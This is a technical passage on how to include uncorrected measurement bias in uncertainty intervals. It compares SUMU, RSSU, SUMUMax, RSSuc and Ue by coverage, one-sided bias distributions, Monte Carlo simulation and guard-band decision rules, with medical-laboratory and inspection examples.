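Medical laboratories have a particular reason to ask for a formula, because accreditation rules or regulators may forbid them to correct the results they report. ISO 15189, the accreditation standard for medical laboratories, requires them to determine measurement uncertainty, and in 2019 ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 20914, on how to do so. Westgard (2021), in *Uncertainty in How to Calculate Measurement Uncertainty*, lists its three options:

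1. The standard uncertainty is the long-term imprecision u(Rw), if the manufacturer has not provided an uncertainty for the calibrator.
2. If this uncertainty is available, the laboratory combines it with u(Rw) in quadrature.
3. If the laboratory has corrected for bias, it also includes the uncertainty of the correction.

Westgard complains that there is no fourth option for a clinically important bias that the laboratory can neither eliminate nor correct. A note in the specification allows laboratories to include uncorrected systematic effects in the uncertainty but does not explain how. In 2021, a Spanish group did this by adding b² to the variances in the second option, which gives RSSuc. The group cited ISO/TS 20914 as a source, but Westgard could not find the formula there.

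He compared four ways of including the bias for a true value of 100, an imprecision of 10 and a bias of +20, so that the laboratory reports 120. With k = 1.96 the intervals are:

| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SUMU | 80.4 | 119.6 |
| RSSU | 92.0 | 148.0 |
| SUMUMax | 80.4 | 159.6 |
| RSSuc | 76.2 | 163.8 |

The SUMU interval stops just short of the reported value because Westgard does not replace a negative half-width with zero. He prefers SUMU and sees no reason why a ban on correcting the result should also apply to the interval that helps doctors interpret it. The SUMU interval gives doctors the right range, but anyone who ignores it and compares the reported 120 with a decision limit of 110 will still draw the wrong conclusion.

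Westgard also notes that SUMUMax resembles "total error", which medical laboratories already use to validate methods and plan quality control. Total error is usually the bias plus 1.65 standard deviations. When the bias is large, this is the same as Synek's Ue.

In *Bias in analytical chemistry*, Frenkel, Farrance and Badrick (2019) reviewed several procedures for uncorrected bias and recommended correcting it wherever possible. They consider a common formula for the standard uncertainty of bias incomplete and possibly wrong, and propose an alternative. In their approach, the standard uncertainty of a result combines the uncertainty of the bias with that of the measurement. To show how well a test agrees with a reference, they draw a probability distribution for each and calculate the percentage by which the two overlap. This shows a bias that a wider interval would hide. For two normal distributions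 with a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 100 % if their means agree and 32 % if they differ by 2.

National guidance has not settled the matter. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *A Guide on Measurement Uncertainty in Medical Testing* (2nd ed., November 2025) tells laboratories to investigate a significant bias and, if possible, eliminate or correct it by recalibration. But if a laboratory has not adjusted its procedure for bias, the guide sets the combined standard uncertainty equal to the imprecision alone. An uncorrected result can therefore have a smaller stated uncertainty than a corrected one, which violates Phillips and colleagues' first requirement.

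The guide's example is creatinine, a substance in blood that doctors use to assess kidney function. The laboratory measures a reference material ten times and gets a mean of 0.3518 mmol/L, compared with the certified value of 0.3427 mmol/L. The bias of 2.7 % is significant by a t test. The laboratory then combines the 1.25 % uncertainty of the bias with an imprecision of 2.81 % and reports a patient's result as 0.1453 ± 0.0089 mmol/L. The example doesn't show a correction. The interval would be right if the laboratory had recalibrated before testing the patient. Otherwise, assuming the bias is proportional, the best estimate is 0.1415 mmol/L and the interval is centred too high. The Spanish group's approach would keep 0.1453 and widen the interval to ±0.0118 mmol/L.

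The wider interval can hide a change in a patient's results over time. According to the Singapore Accreditation Council, two results from the same procedure are measurably different, with 95 % confidence, if they differ by more than 2.77 times the imprecision. For creatinine this is 7.8 %, leaving aside natural variation in the patient. If the laboratory used a standard uncertainty that included the 2.7 % bias, the threshold would rise to 10.7 %. A 9 % increase would then no longer count as a measurable change, even though a proportional bias raises both results by the same percentage and does not affect the comparison.

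## Giving the bias a one-sided probability distribution

Linear addition and quadrature both require a single number for the bias, which laboratories often don't have. A chemist may be sure that a method reads low, because some of the substance always stays behind in the sample, but have only a rough idea of how low. The chemist can then include the bias in the measurement model as a quantity whose probability distribution lies entirely on one side of zero. The mean of the distribution is the correction, and its variance goes into u_c.

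### Effects that act in only one direction

JCGM works through two cases in clause F.2.4.4 of the GUM. The first is the leaning height gauge that Bich used to explain the recent amendment. For a lean of angle β, the height is the reading times cos β, so the reading has to be reduced by the fraction z = 1 − cos β. For small angles this is about β²/2, which is never negative. If β has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then

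mean of z = σ²/2,

variance of z = σ⁴/2.

For a reading of 1,000 mm and σ = 0.02 radians, the mean gives the 0.2 mm correction mentioned earlier, and the variance gives its standard uncertainty, 0.28 mm.

These formulas assume that the gauge can lean only within one vertical plane. If it can lean in any direction, the mean rises to σ² and the variance to σ⁴, so the correction and its standard uncertainty are both 0.4 mm. z then has an exponential distribution, which is highest at zero, falls steadily towards larger values, and always has equal mean and standard deviation.

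The most probable value of z is zero in both cases, so the laboratory has to use the mean for the correction.

The variance also depends on the distribution chosen for the angle. If every angle between −0.035 and +0.035 radians is equally probable, σ is still 0.02 and the correction is still 0.2 mm, but its standard uncertainty falls from 0.28 to 0.18 mm.

JCGM's second case is a titration, in which a chemist adds reagent until a signal appears. The amount added is always a little more than necessary. If the excess is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and C, its mean is C/2 and its variance is C²/12. For a burette that delivers drops of 0.05 ml, C is one drop, so the chemist subtracts 0.025 ml and includes a standard uncertainty of 0.014 ml. A chemist who ignored the direction of the error and assumed a rectangular distribution of ±0.05 ml would make no correction. The standard uncertainty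 would double to 0.029 ml, and the results would be 0.025 ml too high on average.

A rectangular distribution needs an upper limit. If the chemist can't give one, JCGM suggests using the positive half of a normal distribution, called a half-normal distribution. Its mean is σ√(2/π) and its variance is σ²(1 − 2/π), where σ is the standard deviation of the full normal distribution.

### Finding the limits by simulation

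The mean and variance are enough to calculate u_c, but a 95 % interval also depends on the shape of the distribution. Possolo and Bodnar point out in *Redefining Standard Measurement Uncertainty* that even the meaning of y ± u depends on this shape. The interval within one standard deviation of the mean contains 68 % of a normal distribution, 58 % of a rectangular one and 86 % of an exponential one.

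In Supplement 1 to the GUM, JCGM (2008) therefore describes a Monte Carlo method, which works with whole distributions. For the model Y = X + B, which adds the correction B to the indicated quantity X, the laboratory finds a 95 % interval as follows:

1. It chooses the number of trials, M. JCGM recommends at least 200,000 for a 95 % interval, and a million usually gives the width correctly to one or two significant digits.
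2. In each trial, a computer draws a random value of X and a random value of B from their distributions. To draw from an exponential distribution with mean m, it takes a random number r between 0 and 1 and calculates −m·ln r.
3. The computer adds the two values to obtain one possible value of Y.
4. The average of all M values is the best estimate of Y, and their standard deviation is its standard uncertainty.
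5. The computer sorts the values from smallest to largest. With a million trials, the 25,000th and 975,000th values are the limits of the interval.

A million trials of a simple model take a few seconds on an ordinary computer. A laboratory that doesn't want to choose the number of trials, M, in advance can use a version described by JCGM that keeps adding trials until the results are stable.

In one of JCGM's examples, an engineer calibrating a microwave power meter calculates a loss, X₁² + X₂², from two measured quantities, each with a best estimate of 0 and a standard uncertainty of 0.005. Because the loss is a sum of squares, it can't be negative, and it has an exponential distribution with a mean of 50 millionths. The best estimates give a loss of zero. The GUM's formula, extended to allow for the squares, gives the correct standard uncertainty of 50 millionths, but it leads to an interval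 from −98 to +98 millionths. The negative half of this interval is impossible, and the whole interval contains only 86 % of the distribution. The Monte Carlo interval runs from 0 to 150 millionths.

The formula is closer to the simulation if the best estimate of X₁ is 0.05. It then gives 1,515 to 3,485 millionths, and the simulation gives 1,590 to 3,543. JCGM warns that someone who tested software only on cases like this wouldn't notice that the software gives wrong answers near zero.

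### A bias with an exponential distribution

Suppose an instrument reads 0 with a standard uncertainty of 1, and the laboratory knows that it reads low. The size of the bias, B, has an exponential distribution with a mean of 2. The best estimate of Y is therefore 2, and

u_c = √(1² + 2²) = 2.24.

The Monte Carlo method gives a 95 % interval from −1.2 to 7.6. The usual formula with a mean correction gives 2 ± 1.96 × 2.24, or −2.4 to 6.4. SUMU gives the same limits, because its unequal half-widths come from shifting a symmetric interval.

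The interval from the formula still contains 95 % of the distribution, but the remainder is almost all on one side. Y has a 4.7 % probability of lying above the upper limit and only a 0.1 % probability of lying below the lower one. If Y is the concentration of a contaminant, someone who relies on the upper limit runs almost twice the 2.5 % risk they would expect. These probabilities depend on the assumed distribution of B, so they don't guarantee the same coverage for a laboratory whose bias has one fixed value.

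The difference is much smaller when the bias contributes little to u_c. If the mean of B were 0.5 instead of 2, the simulation would give −1.6 to 2.8 and the formula −1.7 to 2.7. This follows from the central limit theorem. A sum of many independent quantities of similar size is approximately normal, whatever the shapes of their distributions. A laboratory therefore needs the simulation mainly when a one-sided effect is the largest source of uncertainty.

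If all 25 readings in a series share the same bias, the program must draw one value of B in each trial and use it for the whole series. The interval for the average then runs from −0.1 to 7.4, hardly narrower than for a single reading, because averaging reduces only the random error. If the program drew a new bias for every reading, the interval would be about 1.2 to 2.9, as if the biases partly cancelled.

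### Equal tails or the shortest interval

The interval from −1.2 to 7.6 leaves out 2.5 % of the distribution at each end. JCGM calls it "probabilistically symmetric", although its limits are not equally far from the best estimate. Many other intervals contain 95 % of the distribution. To find the shortest, the computer takes every pair of values that are 950,000 places apart in the sorted list and chooses the pair with the smallest difference. For a symmetric distribution with a single peak, the shortest interval is the same as the probabilistically symmetric one.

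In the exponential example, the shortest interval runs from −1.6 to 6.6. Its width is 8.3, compared with 8.8 for the interval with equal tails. It leaves out 4.1 % of the probability at the top and 0.9 % at the bottom, so it is narrower mainly because it excludes more of the large biases.

When a distribution has a single peak, the shortest interval always contains the most probable value, which is useful when that value lies at a physical limit. For the power meter, the most probable loss is zero, and the shortest interval starts there. An interval with equal tails would run from about 1 to 184 millionths and exclude zero.

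A disadvantage of the shortest interval is that it depends on the scale. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a work on validating AI methods in physics, notes that an interval calculated for a quantity generally doesn't match the one calculated for a nonlinear function of it. For the bias B alone, the shortest 95 % interval is 0 to 6.0. If a laboratory finds the shortest interval for ln B and converts the limits back, it gets 0.08 to 9.5. The interval with equal tails is 0.05 to 7.4 either way, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the values.

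For a skewed result whose upper limit matters, an interval with equal tails is usually better. If only the upper limit matters, the laboratory can put the whole 5 % above it and state that Y is below 6.2 with 95 % probability. JCGM advises laboratories to report which kind of interval they used.

### How much the shape matters

The exponential distribution was an assumption. Repeating the calculation with two other distributions that also have a mean of 2 shows how much depends on it:

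| Distribution of B | Standard deviation of B | 95 % interval, equal tails | Shortest 95 % interval | Mean correction ± 1.96u_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.00 | −1.2 to 7.6 | −1.6 to 6.6 | −2.4 to 6.4 |
| Half-normal | 1.51 | −1.0 to 6.0 | −1.3 to 5.7 | −1.6 to 5.6 |
| Rectangular, 0 to 4 | 1.15 | −0.9 to 4.9 | −0.9 to 4.9 | −1.0 to 5.0 |

With equal tails, the lower limit changes by 0.3 across the three distributions and the upper limit by 2.7. Values of Y near the lower limit occur when the bias is close to zero and the random error is positive, so the lower limit depends mostly on the random error, which the laboratory can measure. The upper limit depends on the probability of large biases, and the three distributions differ most in that probability.

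Wrongly assuming the rectangular distribution is more serious than wrongly assuming the exponential one. If the laboratory assumes a rectangular distribution but the exponential one is correct, its interval contains only 86 % of the possible values, and the probability that Y lies above the upper limit is 10 %. If it assumes an exponential distribution but the rectangular one is correct, the interval contains 98 % of the possible values but is 50 % wider than necessary.

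The interval also depends on the mean chosen for the distribution. An exponential distribution with a mean of 3 instead of 2 gives an interval from −1.0 to 11.2, so overestimating the mean by one unit raises the upper limit by 3.6.

JCGM's rule for choosing the shape is the principle of maximum entropy. The laboratory takes the distribution with the largest entropy, −∫g(x)·ln g(x)dx, among those that agree with the available information. This choice adds as little further information as possible. If the laboratory knows only a lower and an upper limit, the result is a rectangular distribution. If it knows only a best estimate of a quantity and that the quantity can't be negative, the result is an exponential distribution with that estimate as its mean.

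The rule makes laboratories with the same information choose the same distribution, but it doesn't add to that information. A best estimate of 2 gives an upper limit of 7.6 whether it comes from fifty careful comparisons or a guess. A laboratory with fifty comparisons also knows how much the biases vary and should use that knowledge. JCGM therefore holds the metrologist responsible for the choice and asks for the reason to be recorded.

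### Asymmetric errors in physics

Particle physicists often publish results with unequal upper and lower uncertainties, such as 4.5 with +3.3 and −2.5. In *Asymmetric Errors*, Barlow, Brazzale and Volobouev (2024) found no consistent procedure for handling these uncertainties and compared more than a dozen distributions that could represent them.

The direction of the asymmetry can cause confusion because the uncertainty on the true value is skewed the opposite way from the instrument's errors. In an example from Barlow and colleagues, a device reads 11.7. It is equally likely to read too low or too high, but its low readings are typically off by 1 and its high readings by 5. The uncertainties on the true value are therefore +1 and −5, since the true value may be far below the reading but not far above it. Writing +5 and −1 would describe how the readings scatter. Likewise, an instrument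 with a one-sided upward error needs an interval that extends downwards, and a laboratory that copies the distribution of its errors without reversing the sign will extend the wrong side.

One-sided effects also occur when physicists study systematic errors. They shift an uncertain input by one standard deviation in each direction and see how the result changes. Occasionally the result moves the same way both times, just as the height gauge's reading does whichever way the gauge leans. If the effect is important, Barlow and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with more points and more data. If it is minor, they calculate a mean and variance from the two shifts. When the shifts are equal, their formulas are the same as JCGM's for the half-normal distribution.

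Many physicists combine asymmetric errors by adding the upper uncertainties in quadrature and the lower ones separately in the same way. Barlow and colleagues call this "obviously wrong". The combined error would stay as lopsided as its components however many there were, but by the central limit theorem, the sum should become more symmetric. For two independent errors, each +1.5 and −0.5, the separate sums are +2.1 and −0.7. A model made from two half-normal distributions gives +1.9 and −1.0, and also moves the central value up by 0.41. A model based on a parabola gives +2.1 and −1.1, with a shift of 0.53.

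The central value moves because medians don't add. D'Agostini (2004), in *Asymmetric Uncertainties*, argues that any result published with asymmetric uncertainties has a biased central value, compared with one that uses all the available information. In the exponential example, the most probable value of Y is 1.0, the median is 1.6 and the mean is 2.0. Of these, only the mean gives the right total on average when results are added. Adding the most probable values of ten such independent results gives a total that is 10 too low on average. A laboratory that reports a skewed interval should therefore also give the mean and standard uncertainty, so that others can use the result in their own calculations.

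Barlow and colleagues found that most of the models they tested agree to about two significant figures for moderate asymmetries but not for large ones, which some models can't represent at all. They strongly recommend repeating any calculation with at least two models. They also suggest that anyone unwilling to shift the central value should go back to symmetric errors.

### Is the shape invented?

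The main objection to a one-sided distribution is that the laboratory has often made up its shape. Colclough objected to assigning a distribution to any systematic error because nobody had observed such a distribution. The problem is worse here because the upper limit depends so strongly on the shape chosen. *Asymmetric Systematic Errors* (Barlow, 2003) concludes that the treatment of such errors lacks "secure foundations" and that they need careful handling if they can't be avoided. JCGM acknowledges in the GUM that laboratories generally know little about the extreme parts of their distributions, so it considers intervals of 99 % and above especially hard to justify.

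The usual reply is that the alternatives also make assumptions. A laboratory that corrects by exactly 2 and includes no uncertainty for the correction in effect assumes a distribution with no width. Its interval, 0.0 to 4.0, contains only 69 % of the values of Y if the bias is exponentially distributed.

A symmetric distribution around zero instead assumes that the instrument is as likely to read high as low, which the laboratory knows to be false. If this distribution has the same mean square as the exponential distribution, the interval is ±5.9. The interval extends far below −1.2, where Y is very unlikely to be, yet Y has a 6 % probability of exceeding the upper limit. RSSuc gives the same interval if u_c includes the uncertainty of the correction.

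The reply justifies using what the laboratory knows about the direction of the bias, but it doesn't justify any particular upper limit. How serious the objection is therefore depends on where the distribution's shape came from. For the gauge that can lean in any direction, the exponential distribution follows from geometry and a normal distribution of the lean, which someone could check with a level. For the titration, the size of a drop limits the excess. A chemist who knows only that some of the substance stays behind has no such mechanism, so reporting both upper limits, 4.9 with a rectangular distribution and 7.6 with an exponential one, is more honest than reporting either alone. Measuring the bias on more samples would narrow the choice of distribution, especially if they included the kinds of sample most likely to have a large bias.

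## Which schemes keep nominal coverage when the bias is known and fixed

A laboratory that knows its bias δ doesn't need to choose a distribution for it. Each result differs from the true value by δ plus a random error, and one formula gives the coverage of any symmetric interval.

### The coverage formula

If the laboratory knows δ exactly, the random error ε has a standard deviation of u_c. The interval y ± U contains Y when ε lies between −U − δ and U − δ, so for normally distributed errors the coverage is

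Φ((U − δ)/u_c) − Φ((−U − δ)/u_c).

The symmetric schemes differ only in U. For u_c = 1, δ = 2 and k = 2, SUMUMax has U = 4 and its coverage is Φ(2) − Φ(−6), or 97.7 %. RSSU has U = 2.83 and its coverage is Φ(0.83) − Φ(−4.83), or 79.6 %.

SUMU needs a separate calculation because its half-widths are unequal. When neither half-width is zero, its interval covers Y whenever ε lies within ±k·u_c, the same condition as for a corrected result. For a positive bias larger than k·u_c, the interval covers Y when ε lies between −δ and k·u_c.

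The table gives the coverage for k = 2 and, in brackets, the full interval width in units of u_c. Ue is set to give exactly 95 % coverage.

| Scheme | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance | 95.4 % (4.0) | 92.7 % (4.0) | 84.0 % (4.0) | 50.0 % (4.0) | 15.9 % (4.0) |
| SUMU | 95.4 % (4.0) | 95.4 % (4.0) | 95.4 % (4.0) | 95.4 % (4.0) | 97.6 % (5.0) |
| SUMUMax | 95.4 % (4.0) | 97.6 % (5.0) | 97.7 % (6.0) | 97.7 % (8.0) | 97.7 % (10.0) |
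| Ue | 95.0 % (3.9) | 95.0 % (4.4) | 95.0 % (5.3) | 95.0 % (7.3) | 95.0 % (9.3) |
| RSSuc | 95.4 % (4.0) | 95.6 % (4.5) | 96.6 % (5.7) | 99.3 % (8.9) | 99.96 % (12.6) |
| RSSU | 95.4 % (4.0) | 93.6 % (4.1) | 89.1 % (4.5) | 79.6 % (5.7) | 72.8 % (7.2) |

Of the five schemes that allow for the bias, only RSSU falls below its nominal coverage. The shortfall is small at r = 0.5, but at r = 1 the interval misses the measurand more than twice as often as it should. At r = 2, RSSU is 40 % wider than SUMU but has lower coverage, because most of the added width is on the side where the measurand is unlikely to be.

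These values agree with the curves that Phillips and colleagues plotted for SUMU, RSSuc and RSSU. In their plots, SUMU keeps its nominal coverage until the bias ratio exceeds k and is slightly too wide after that. It is the narrowest of the three for every bias and all the coverage factors they tried (1, 2 and 3).

### Large biases

When the bias is large, the second term of the formula is negligible and the coverage depends only on U − |δ|, the largest random error in the direction of the bias that the interval still covers.

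SUMUMax always leaves a margin of 2u_c beyond the bias, so its coverage levels off at Φ(2), or 97.7 %, as the bias grows. SUMU approaches the same value. Ue leaves a margin of 1.645u_c, which is just enough for 95 % coverage.

For RSSU, the room shrinks as the bias grows. In units of u_c it is

√(k² + r²) − r ≈ k²/(2r).

Under RSSU, the expanded uncertainty exceeds the bias by √(k² + r²) − r standard uncertainties, where r is the ratio of the bias to the standard uncertainty. With k = 2 and r = 10, this margin is only 0.2 and the coverage is 58 %. As r increases, coverage approaches 50 %, because the interval includes the true value when the random error opposes the bias but almost never when the two have the same sign. A larger coverage factor only delays the decline. With k = 3, the nominal coverage is 99.7 %, but RSSU gives 89 % at r = 3.

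For RSSuc, the room is

k·√(1 + r²) − r ≈ (k − 1)·r.

With k = 2, the RSSuc uncertainty grows in proportion to the bias and its coverage approaches 100 %. With k = 1, RSSuc is identical to RSSU, and its coverage falls from 68.3 % without a bias to 65.3 % at r = 1 and 56.4 % at r = 3, approaching 50 % as r increases further.

Economists face a related problem when they accept a small bias in an estimate to reduce its random error. Kaplan and Liu (2025), in *Confidence intervals for intentionally biased estimators*, centre an interval on such an estimate but take its width from the standard error of an unbiased one. If both estimates have the same mean squared error, that standard error is √(u_c² + δ²), and the interval is the same as the RSSuc interval.

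Kaplan and Liu found numerically that the coverage never falls below the nominal level if that level is at least 91.7 %, which corresponds to k of about 1.73. The worst-case coverage is 89.995 % at a nominal 90 % and 80.1 % at a nominal 81 %. At nominal levels below 68.3 %, a large bias can reduce the coverage to almost nothing. RSSuc is therefore safe for the usual k = 2 or 3, but it doesn't meet the requirement of Phillips and colleagues for sufficient coverage at every coverage factor. Someone who reads y ± √(u_c² + δ²) as an ordinary 68 % interval will be wrong more often than they expect.

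### The narrowest symmetric interval

In one of Kaplan and Liu's examples, the biased estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a bias of 0.87. For nominal 95 % coverage, RSSuc gives an interval of ±1.96, which covers the true value 98.6 % of the time. Kaplan and Liu show that a 14 % narrower interval, ±1.69, is enough. They calculate it the same way as Synek's Ue, as 0.87 + 1.645 × 0.5.

The half-width of Ue is the 95th percentile of the absolute error |δ + ε|, which follows a folded normal distribution (the distribution of a normal variable's absolute value). Zou and Ding (2026), in *Bias-aware meta-analysis*, use this distribution to combine studies whose biases are unknown but limited in size. They prove that it gives the shortest interval that is symmetric around the combined estimate and has the required coverage.

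Suppose each study has a standard error of 1 and a bias of at most 0.5. Averaging four studies halves the standard error, but all the biases could have the same sign, so the bias ratio may be as high as 1. The multiplier is then 2.65 instead of 1.96, and the half-width is 1.32. With sixteen studies, the bias ratio may reach 2 and the half-width is 0.91. The half-width cannot fall below 0.5, however many studies there are.

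An upper bound on the bias is enough here because the coverage of a symmetric interval with a fixed width always falls as the bias grows. As δ increases, the range of ε for which the interval contains the true value shifts away from zero, losing values near the peak of the normal distribution and gaining less probable ones. A half-width that gives nominal coverage at the largest possible bias therefore gives more than nominal coverage at any smaller one.

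*Functional-Specific Information Borrowing under Limited Overlap* (2026) uses the same interval and gives r + 1.96 as the upper limit for its multiplier at the 95 % level, so Ue is never wider than SUMUMax with k = 1.96. The guarantee requires normal errors of known variance and a correct bound on the bias. Estimating the bound from the same results that the interval describes invalidates the guarantee.

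### Two comparisons from 2005

Synek (2005), in *Attempts to include uncorrected bias in the measurement uncertainty*, compared four existing methods by the coverage, width and position of their intervals before proposing his own. His top-ranked method gives the same intervals as correcting the bias, but he suspected that few analysts used it because its intervals are not symmetric. Of the three symmetric methods, two reached at least 95 % coverage and the third fell short even for small biases. By their descriptions, the top-ranked method matches SUMU, the two with sufficient coverage match SUMUMax and RSSuc, and the one that fell short matches RSSU.

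O'Donnell and Hibbert's simulation, in which always correcting gave the best results, also included strategies that depend on whether the bias is significant. Of the methods that enlarge the uncertainty, they preferred SUMUMax. This is consistent with the table, where SUMUMax's coverage stays between 95.4 % and 97.7 %.

Always correcting performs better than correcting only significant biases, because the significance test fails to detect many biases that are large enough to matter. Suppose the random error and the estimate of the bias each have a standard deviation of 1, and the true bias is 2. The standard uncertainty of a corrected result is √2, so its interval is ±2.83 and covers the measurand 95.4 % of the time. A laboratory that corrects only if its estimate is larger than 2 will do so half the time. In the other half it leaves the bias in, and coverage in those cases is 79.6 %, even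 if it keeps the ±2.83 interval. Its overall coverage is 87.5 %.

In the simulation paper, O'Donnell and Hibbert advised laboratories to analyse a certified reference material once in every run and correct the run's results by the difference between the measured and certified values. In a comment titled *Do we really need to account for run bias*, Kadis called this advice logically inconsistent and argued that O'Donnell and Hibbert had misinterpreted measurement uncertainty as something estimated from repeated measurements under unchanged conditions. O'Donnell and Hibbert (2007) replied under the same title that the GUM requires correction for all recognised systematic effects, so the answer was "unequivocally" yes.

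The disagreement affects the width of the interval more than its coverage. Suppose single analyses within a run have a standard deviation of 1, and the run bias varies from run to run with a standard deviation of s. Correcting the result with a single analysis of the reference material gives a standard uncertainty of √(1 + 1), if the certified value is exact. Leaving the result uncorrected and including the variation between runs gives √(1 + s²). Both intervals have nominal coverage over many runs, but the corrected one is narrower only if s is larger than 1.

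### Decisions that depend on one limit

Many decisions depend on only one end of the interval. A food inspector, for example, needs to know whether the amount of a contaminant could be above the legal maximum. If the method reads low because some of the contaminant stays behind in the sample, the inspector's risk is the probability that the true value lies above the upper limit of the interval:

Φ((|δ| − U₊)/u_c),

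where U₊ is the upper half-width. For k = 2, and for Ue at 95 %, this gives:

| Scheme | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance | 2.3 % | 6.7 % | 15.9 % | 50.0 % | 84.1 % |
| SUMU and SUMUMax | 2.3 % | 2.3 % | 2.3 % | 2.3 % | 2.3 % |
| Ue | 2.5 % | 4.6 % | 5.0 % | 5.0 % | 5.0 % |
| RSSuc | 2.3 % | 4.1 % | 3.4 % | 0.7 % | 0.04 % |
| RSSU | 2.3 % | 5.9 % | 10.8 % | 20.4 % | 27.2 % |

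SUMU, SUMUMax and the corrected result have the same upper limit, y + |δ| + 2u_c. SUMUMax is wider only at the lower end, which doesn't help the inspector.

Once the bias reaches u_c, nearly all the misses of RSSU are above the upper limit. At r = 1, the true value is outside the interval 10.9 % of the time but below the lower limit only about 0.1 % of the time. Nearly all of the 5 % of misses with Ue are also above the upper limit. Ue is acceptable if the inspector wants 95 % confidence in the upper limit alone, but an inspector who assumes that a 95 % interval leaves 2.5 % at each end runs about twice the expected risk of a true value above the upper limit.

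RSSuc is less cautious here than its overall coverage suggests. Eurachem/CITAC's *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty from in-house precision and recovery data* (2026) describes this kind of quadrature as conservative because it produces a large uncertainty. With k = 2, the whole interval covers at least 95.4 %, but for small biases the risk at the upper limit is higher than the 2.3 % for a corrected result. It reaches 4.2 % at r = 0.58 and doesn't return to 2.3 % until r = 1.33, where RSSuc becomes wider than SUMUMax.

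Suppose the legal maximum is 10 mg/kg and the laboratory measures 6.5 mg/kg with a method that reads 2 mg/kg low and has a u_c of 1 mg/kg. The best estimate is 8.5 mg/kg, and the probability that the sample exceeds the maximum is 6.7 %. The upper limit of the uncertainty interval is 9.3 mg/kg with RSSU, 10.1 with Ue, 10.5 with SUMU or SUMUMax and 11.0 with RSSuc. An inspector who requires this limit to be below 10 mg/kg would pass the sample only with RSSU. With that scheme, they would pass readings up to 7.17 mg/kg, for which the probability of exceeding the maximum is 20 %.

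If the size of the bias is in doubt, the laboratory can report how large the bias could be without changing the conclusion. Zou and Ding recommend reporting the largest bias for which a statistically significant result would remain significant. For the contaminant, the laboratory would report the largest bias for which the sample would still pass with 95 % confidence, which is 10 − 6.5 − 1.645, or about 1.85 mg/kg. The inspector can then judge whether the bias could be larger than that.

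### Guard bands

Inspectors often build the uncertainty into the decision rule. In its guide to conformity assessment, JCGM distinguishes the tolerance limit, which the true value must not exceed, from the acceptance limit, which the inspector compares with the reading. The gap between them is the guard band. Without one, an item whose reading is exactly at the tolerance limit has a 50 % chance of being outside it. ISO 14253-1 sets a default guard band of U = 2u, and JCGM calculates that the probability of accepting a bad item is then at most 2.3 %.

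That figure applies to corrected results. Suppose instead that an instrument reads 2u too low and the inspector applies the usual guard band of 2u below an upper tolerance limit. The best estimate for an item that reads at the acceptance limit is then equal to the tolerance limit, so the item has a 50 % probability of being out of tolerance. To keep the risk at 2.3 %, the guard band has to be 4u, which is the upper half-width of SUMU. The lower half-width is zero, so a lower tolerance limit would need no guard band.

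An inspector can also place the acceptance limit outside the tolerance, to be sure that an item is bad before rejecting it. In JCGM's example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2 % on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. They issue a ticket only for readings of 107 km/h or more, where the probability that the driver was speeding is at least 99.9 %. If the radar reads 2 km/h too high and nobody corrects it, a reading of 107 km/h corresponds to a best estimate of 105 km/h, and the probability that the driver was within the limit rises from 0.05 % to 0.9 %. Raising the threshold to 109 km/h would restore the original protection.

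Eurachem/CITAC warns that uncorrected bias can seriously affect the risks of such decisions when the bias is significant compared with the permitted range, and that laboratories may have to change their decision rule. The guide also repeats an earlier assessment by Eurolab, a European association of laboratories, that there is no generally accepted procedure for uncorrected bias.

### How much of the tolerance each scheme uses

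In the example that Phillips and colleagues used to compare how much of the tolerance each scheme takes up, the tolerance is ±8u_c, the bias is 4u_c and k = 2. The effect on the parts also depends on where the accepted readings lie. If the instrument reads high, the results in units of u_c are:

| Scheme | Share of tolerance used | Accepted readings | Same readings after correction | Highest risk of accepting a bad part |
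|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 25 % | – | −6.0 to +6.0 | 2.3 % |
| SUMU | 37.5 % | −2.0 to +8.0 | −6.0 to +4.0 | 2.3 % |
| RSSU | 56 % | −3.5 to +3.5 | −7.5 to −0.5 | 32 % |
| Ue | 71 % | −2.4 to +2.4 | −6.4 to −1.6 | 5 % |
| SUMUMax | 75 % | −2.0 to +2.0 | −6.0 to −2.0 | 2.3 % |
| RSSuc | 103 % | none | none | – |

The symmetric schemes do more damage than is clear from the share of the tolerance they use up. A part of exactly the right size reads 4u_c too high on average, which is outside the accepted range for RSSU, Ue and SUMUMax. The factory would reject such a part 68 % of the time with RSSU and 98 % with SUMUMax, while accepting parts close to the lower tolerance limit. RSSU uses up less of the tolerance than Ue or SUMUMax, but part of that difference comes from accepting parts too close to the lower limit, where almost one in three may be bad.

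With SUMU, the factory accepts perfect parts almost every time. It rejects only those with a corrected deviation between +4u_c and +6u_c, because of the rule that replaces a negative half-width with zero.

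## What coverage means when the error is fixed

The coverage figures for SUMU, Ue and the other schemes assume that the laboratory knows its bias δ exactly. In practice it has an estimate, d, which it often determines only once, when it calibrates the instrument or validates the method, and then subtracts from every result. If d is too high by an amount e, every corrected result is too low by e, and repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the error.

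Suppose the random error and the estimate of the bias both have a standard uncertainty of 1. The combined standard uncertainty of a corrected result is √2, and k = 2 gives U = 2.83. For a particular e, the coverage of (y − d) ± 2.83 is

Φ(2.83 − e) − Φ(−2.83 − e).

| Error in the bias estimate, e | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5 % |
| 1 | 96.6 % |
| 2 | 79.6 % |
| 3 | 43.2 % |

These are conditional coverages, the long-run success rates of laboratories with a particular fixed error. The average coverage over all possible values of e is 95.4 %, but individual laboratories' rates vary. If e follows a normal distribution, half of all laboratories are right more than 98.4 % of the time, and 24 % are right less than 95 % of the time. Fewer than one laboratory in twenty has an error larger than 2, but these laboratories produce a third of all the intervals that miss the true value.

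The contrast is sharper if each result is the average of 25 readings, which reduces the random uncertainty to 0.2 and U to 2.04. A laboratory whose estimate is off by 1 is now practically always right, while one whose estimate is off by 2.5 is right 1 % of the time. When there is almost no random error left, 95 % is the proportion of laboratories that are always right, and the other 5 % are always wrong, although their certificates state the same uncertainty.

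A laboratory can defend the figure of 95 % as a degree of belief about one result or as a success rate over many laboratories. It can also justify the figure by widening the interval until the coverage is at least 95 % for every bias it considers possible.

### Probability as degree of belief

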